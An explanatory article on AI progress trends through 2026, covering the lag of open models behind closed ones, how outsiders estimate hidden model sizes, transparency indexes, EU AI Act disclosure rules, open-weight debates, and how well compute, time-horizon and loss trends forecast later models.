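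The choice of benchmarks matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers of open models may tune them more closely to public tests, or the public questions may have entered their training data. Estimates for 2024 also disagree. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, which put it only 71 days behind, but by SemiAnalysis's measure no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 that December.

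Most of the recent estimates of the gap between open and closed models are well below the gap in 2023, when open models took about a year after ChatGPT's release to match GPT-3.5. But these estimates compare only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### GPT-4 and undisclosed sizes

OpenAI published a 98-page report on GPT-4 in March 2023. It gives test results and describes safety work, but leaves out the number of parameters, the hardware, the training compute and how OpenAI put together the training text. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

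OpenAI had a clear competitive reason to keep the parameter count secret. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper on Chinchilla had shown other companies how to get better results from the same compute, and Meta soon used a similar ratio of training tokens to parameters for LLaMA-65B. The safety reason for withholding the size is weaker, because a parameter count does not help anyone misuse a model through an API. It could help another developer build an equally capable model with fewer precautions, but keeping it secret for that reason also protects OpenAI from competitors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason and that safety would become more important later. He also said that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

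OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users immediately and to API developers through another waiting list. In July it opened the GPT-4 API to existing paying customers. People could use GPT-4 far more easily than Gopher, but they knew much less about how it was made.

Google followed in May with a report on PaLM 2 that gave no parameter or token counts. It stated only that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute. A few days later, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

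6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or almost three times PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴. The leaked figures agree with both of Google's statements, which makes them plausible. But many other pairs of numbers would agree with those statements too, and Google has not confirmed these.

The figures usually given for GPT-4 have less support. According to unconfirmed reports from July 2023, it is a mixture-of-experts model that has about 1.8 trillion parameters, uses about 280 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training it would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine times PaLM's compute.

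### How outsiders estimate hidden sizes

Erdil's estimates from speed and price can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and Li's estimates from factual knowledge by a factor of three or more in either direction. Another method can find a model's width almost exactly. The last step of a transformer turns a list of d numbers, where d is the width, into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because those d numbers determine all the scores, complete lists of scores can vary in only d independent ways. Given more than d such lists from different prompts, a standard calculation finds how many are independent, and that number is d.

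APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but OpenAI's let users add a chosen amount to any token's score. A user could work out the whole list by raising one token after another into the few top results that the API showed. In March 2024, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind used this method to find that OpenAI's two smallest GPT-3 models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. A group at the University of Southern California estimated a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI then changed its API to make the method much harder to use.

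The width estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if exact, leaves the model's size very uncertain because the number of layers and experts is unknown. LLaMA 7B and Mixtral both have a width of 4,096, but Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, about seven times as many. Training tokens are even harder to estimate from outside, because the amount of training text does not affect how fast a model of a given size responds.

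### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities built the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure disclosure more broadly. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes its training compute, data sources or rules for users.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
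| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that scores in the first edition, in 2023, ranged from 12 to 54. Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies to submit reports, instead of relying on public documents as they had in 2023. Companies disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not published before.

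*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition of the index. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their models and what effects this had. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for, so this overlap, which Brown and colleagues had examined for GPT-3, had become harder to assess for newer models.

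The average fell from 58 to 41, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers replaced the indicators in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several now set a higher standard. The group of companies also changed, and six of the 13, including Mistral, did not submit reports, so the researchers looked for their information themselves. Some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure a year later.

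Open weights did not guarantee a high score. Among developers that publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Outsiders who have a model's weights still do not know its training data and compute unless the developer discloses that information.

### What developers must document under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters, the model's design, the origin and amount of training data, the training compute and the known or estimated energy use. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The authorities must keep it confidential, so the public may still not learn the size of a closed model.

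Developers also have to publish a summary of their training data. On the official form, they report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. BERT's corpus of about 4.5 billion tokens and Llama 2's 2 trillion would both fall in that band.

Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the technical documentation requirement if their developers publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They still need the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, whose developers also have to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM used about a quarter of that amount, and GPT-4 would be above the threshold if the unconfirmed figures are roughly right.

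### Arguments about open weights

Solaiman calls concentration of power one of the most prominent reasons to give people access to models. Few companies have the data and computers to train a large model, and if they also control all use of it, they decide what everyone else can do with it. Critics reply that downloading a model does not give anyone the means to train the next one. Meta alone decided whether there would be a Llama 3, and its Llama 2 licence kept competitors from using the model's output. Still, people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer changes the price, the rules or the model itself.

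Mozilla gives examples of people who need that independence. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, which a hosted model could not do. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. But such uses mostly need small models, so they are a weak argument for publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

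Research is a stronger reason to publish weights. Baherwani and colleagues could trace sudden improvements to particular attention heads only because EleutherAI had published Pythia's weights at many points during training. Ordinary APIs don't allow this. A company can give outside researchers similar access without publishing anything, and Anthropic has brought in evaluators with access similar to that of its employees. However, the company then chooses who gets access, and few people can take part.

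The main argument against open weights is that nobody can undo a release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developer builds in and how the developer tests them. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so benefits commercially if others accept this view. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and recent open models are capable enough for this to matter. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

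Supporters of open weights answer that closed models have the same abilities first, and that users can often get around their safeguards too. Solaiman notes that people can attack a system even when they can only send it queries. Open models also trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, which gives defenders some time to find weaknesses with closed models before attackers get comparable open ones. This delay helps only if defenders use it, and a developer that has released a model's weights can't cut off an abuser as an API provider can.

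Governments would find it hard to reverse the spread of open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have removed copies people already had or stopped Chinese developers, who made the best open-weight models. It could have kept American companies from building on new models, and perhaps weakened those developers' reasons for publishing them.

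### Release practice in 2026

Companies now often choose a different form of access for each model. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first large language models with published weights since GPT-2. It sells access to its leading models through ChatGPT and an API. In November 2026, it limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). This limit resembles the approval process for GPT-3 in 2020, but applies to one especially risky kind of model.

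Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause did not affect models already released, and Claude Fable 5.2 was still the best publicly available model in Raschka's comparison three days later.

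In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay in training, which is separate from the pause on releases. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This wait addresses a risk that a pause on releases does not, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

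*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Raschka gives a lag of only three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. If Anthropic holds back new models while Moonshot keeps publishing weights, the lag between public models will probably shrink, even if Anthropic's unreleased models keep improving just as fast.

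## How well the trends predicted later models

Of these trends, growth in parameter counts was the worst guide to later models, because it overestimated their size. Forecasts of test scores were also poor, but they underestimated later models, which improved much faster than people expected. Training compute and the length of tasks that models can complete grew more steadily, although progress on long tasks has sped up since 2023.

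### Parameter counts

The single trend that Villalobos and colleagues fitted to notable systems from 2018 to 2022 has model size doubling about every 4.2 months. Extended for three years from GPT-3, it gives

174.6 billion × 2^(36/4.2) ≈ 66 trillion parameters

by May 2023. That is more than 120 times the size of PaLM and 37 times the unconfirmed figure for GPT-4. Even rounding matters over three years. The same trend, expressed as 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, gives 88 trillion.

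After Chinchilla, developers used much more of their extra compute for training on more text, rather than using most of it to add parameters as the trend had assumed. Training a 66-trillion-parameter model on only 300 billion tokens would have taken 47 times PaLM's compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have needed about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the estimated stock of public text.

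GPT-3 was also a bad starting point, because it was far larger than most systems of its time and the trend line describes systems of all sizes. Villalobos and colleagues did not make this forecast. Their alternative reading, in which the very largest models had stopped growing, would have led to a much more accurate forecast.

Scaling laws can predict a model's size from its training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 121 times as much as GPT-3. The table compares the actual model with two predictions for that amount of compute.

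| Method | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 exponents, extended from GPT-3 | 5,800 | 1.1 |
| DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter | 560 | 11 |
| Actual model | 405 | 15.6 |

The 2020 scaling exponents predict a model 14 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B, trained on one-fourteenth as much text. DeepMind's rule predicts both figures to within about 40%. Meta chose the model's size using its own scaling law, so the comparison is partly a test of whether two studies agree. Neither method would have predicted the size of a deliberately small model such as Llama 3 8B.

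### Forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind MMLU, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics competitions.

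Forecasters assigned probabilities across the whole range of possible scores. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the payment rule paid them the most, on average, for entering the probabilities they believed. The table gives their central forecasts and the best scores developers had reported by each date.

| Benchmark | Forecast made | Forecast for | Predicted (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
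| MMLU | 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1 | 69.3 (PaLM) |
| MMLU | 2021 | June 2023 | 63.4 | 86.4 (GPT-4) |
| MMLU | 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5 | 86.4 (GPT-4) |
| MATH | 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 (Minerva) |

In March 2022, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU benchmark, already above what forecasters in 2021 had predicted for June 2023. Their forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, were even further off. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. On June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced that Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text, had scored 50.3%.

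Both 2022 results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. One forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit, but that he would very probably still have missed the MATH result. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, however, progress was somewhat slower than forecasters predicted.

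Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and did better. The MMLU result for June 2023 fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution, and the MATH result at the 41st. He said at the time that Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% for MMLU looked too low because combining two existing methods should give 74.2%. When he reviewed his reasoning a year later, he found that he had estimated the benefit of larger models while holding the amount of training text constant. Forecasts based on parameter counts also leave out growth in training text.

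### Growth in training compute

A forecast made in 2020 from OpenAI's models alone would have greatly overestimated training compute. Training GPT-1 took 0.96 petaFLOP/s-days and training GPT-3 took 3,640, an increase of about 74-fold a year. At that rate, a model appearing 23 months after GPT-3, in April 2022, would have taken almost 14 million petaFLOP/s-days. PaLM appeared that month and took 29,300, so the forecast would have been about 470 times too high.

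The early growth in training compute could not last because it started from so little. A large company could multiply GPT-1's compute thousands of times with existing hardware. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by the same factor would have required about 150 machines like the one that trained PaLM, all running for three months.

Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its later estimate for the largest language models is about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold a year gives 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, a range that includes the unconfirmed figure of 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. This agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Epoch AI fitted its trend to data that included models from this period. The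 same rates applied from GPT-4 give 4 to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but developers of the leading models no longer publish the numbers needed to check this.

Compute is also a better single predictor of loss than parameter count, because it reflects both model size and the amount of training text. The table lists the losses of five models as calculated with the corrected version of DeepMind's formula.

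| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5.0 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 | 1.974 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 8.6 | 1.995 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 25.3 | 1.950 |

In nine of the ten possible pairs of these five models, the model with more compute has the lower predicted loss. The model with more parameters has the lower predicted loss in only seven. The one exception for compute is Megatron-Turing NLG, which used more compute than Chinchilla but has a higher predicted loss because it was far too large for its compute budget. These losses were calculated from a formula rather than measured on the five models, which used different text and tokenizers.

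In 2020, a forecaster could hardly have noticed a difference between ranking models by parameters and ranking them by compute. OpenAI had trained all eight versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so both rankings gave the same order.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike MMLU scores, this measure has no maximum.

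METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

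P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks and not how long the model works, which is usually much less than the human time. Nor does a model succeed half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

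METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2 in 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From 2023 onwards it was 131 days, and from 2024 onwards only 89.

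The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted by starting from GPT-4's revised horizon and doubling it every 196 days.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | 95% range | Forecast (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 44 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 78 |
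| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 114 |

The forecasts fall further behind with each model. But GPT-4's horizon is uncertain, and starting from the top of its range would raise the last forecast to 226 minutes, within the range for Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the January values are approximate.

A tenfold increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could explain some of the faster growth after 2023, but not the growth from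 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the trend less than it affects individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend by making those tasks look shorter than they are.

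Even people who followed this trend closely underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was accelerating. By early March, her forecast seemed much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was mainly evidence that METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

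METR's newest revision, from 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

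### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kinds of trend would have forecast well. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series and used them to predict the next six months. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date.

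Progress had sped up on three of the four measures of ability: a general index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For these three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not establish an exact growth rate.

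The fourth measure, an index of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained them for. The three measures that accelerated are all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. A forecast that extended the trend from 2018 to 2023 would have missed the acceleration in these subjects, but may have been more accurate in others.

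### Loss measurements from 2022 to 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss measurements for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety limits. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

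In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the slower rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, reaching it around the start of 2030, but it got there by November 2026.

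Scaling laws instead predict that if compute grows at a constant rate, each year's improvement in loss will be smaller than the last. Under the corrected DeepMind formula, with the best split between parameters and tokens, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that scale can still reduce.

The same reasoning suggests that the slow period was the unusual one. Under any such power law, loss can fall seven times as fast only if the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which includes the benefit of better methods, rises to at least its seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year before 2026, it would then have had to grow at least 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, in a year. That is hard to believe, so OpenAI's effective compute had probably been growing much more slowly than the industry trend before 2026, unless new methods changed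 the scaling law itself.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from post-training and reasoning. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its main training runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year, well between the two fitted rates.

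Measurement error may explain part of the fall that began in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that change came in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain the fall.

### Loss and ability after 2023

Until 2023, loss was a good guide to what a model could do. Tests of Meta's OPT models showed that perplexity predicted few-shot scores on 74 BIG-bench tasks regardless of model size. Reasoning models weakened this link. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

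Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after its main training run. But loss does not measure the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

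In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a forecast based on loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's general index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (95% range: 35–75%). About half of the recent progress in open models therefore came from something other than lower loss. The share could differ for closed models.

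No break like the one in OpenAI's loss data has appeared so far in general measures of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model with a much lower loss may gain less than expected from reasoning at length.

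According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A fall to that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the rate since February 2026, a little over a year at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and about three years at the rate before the break.
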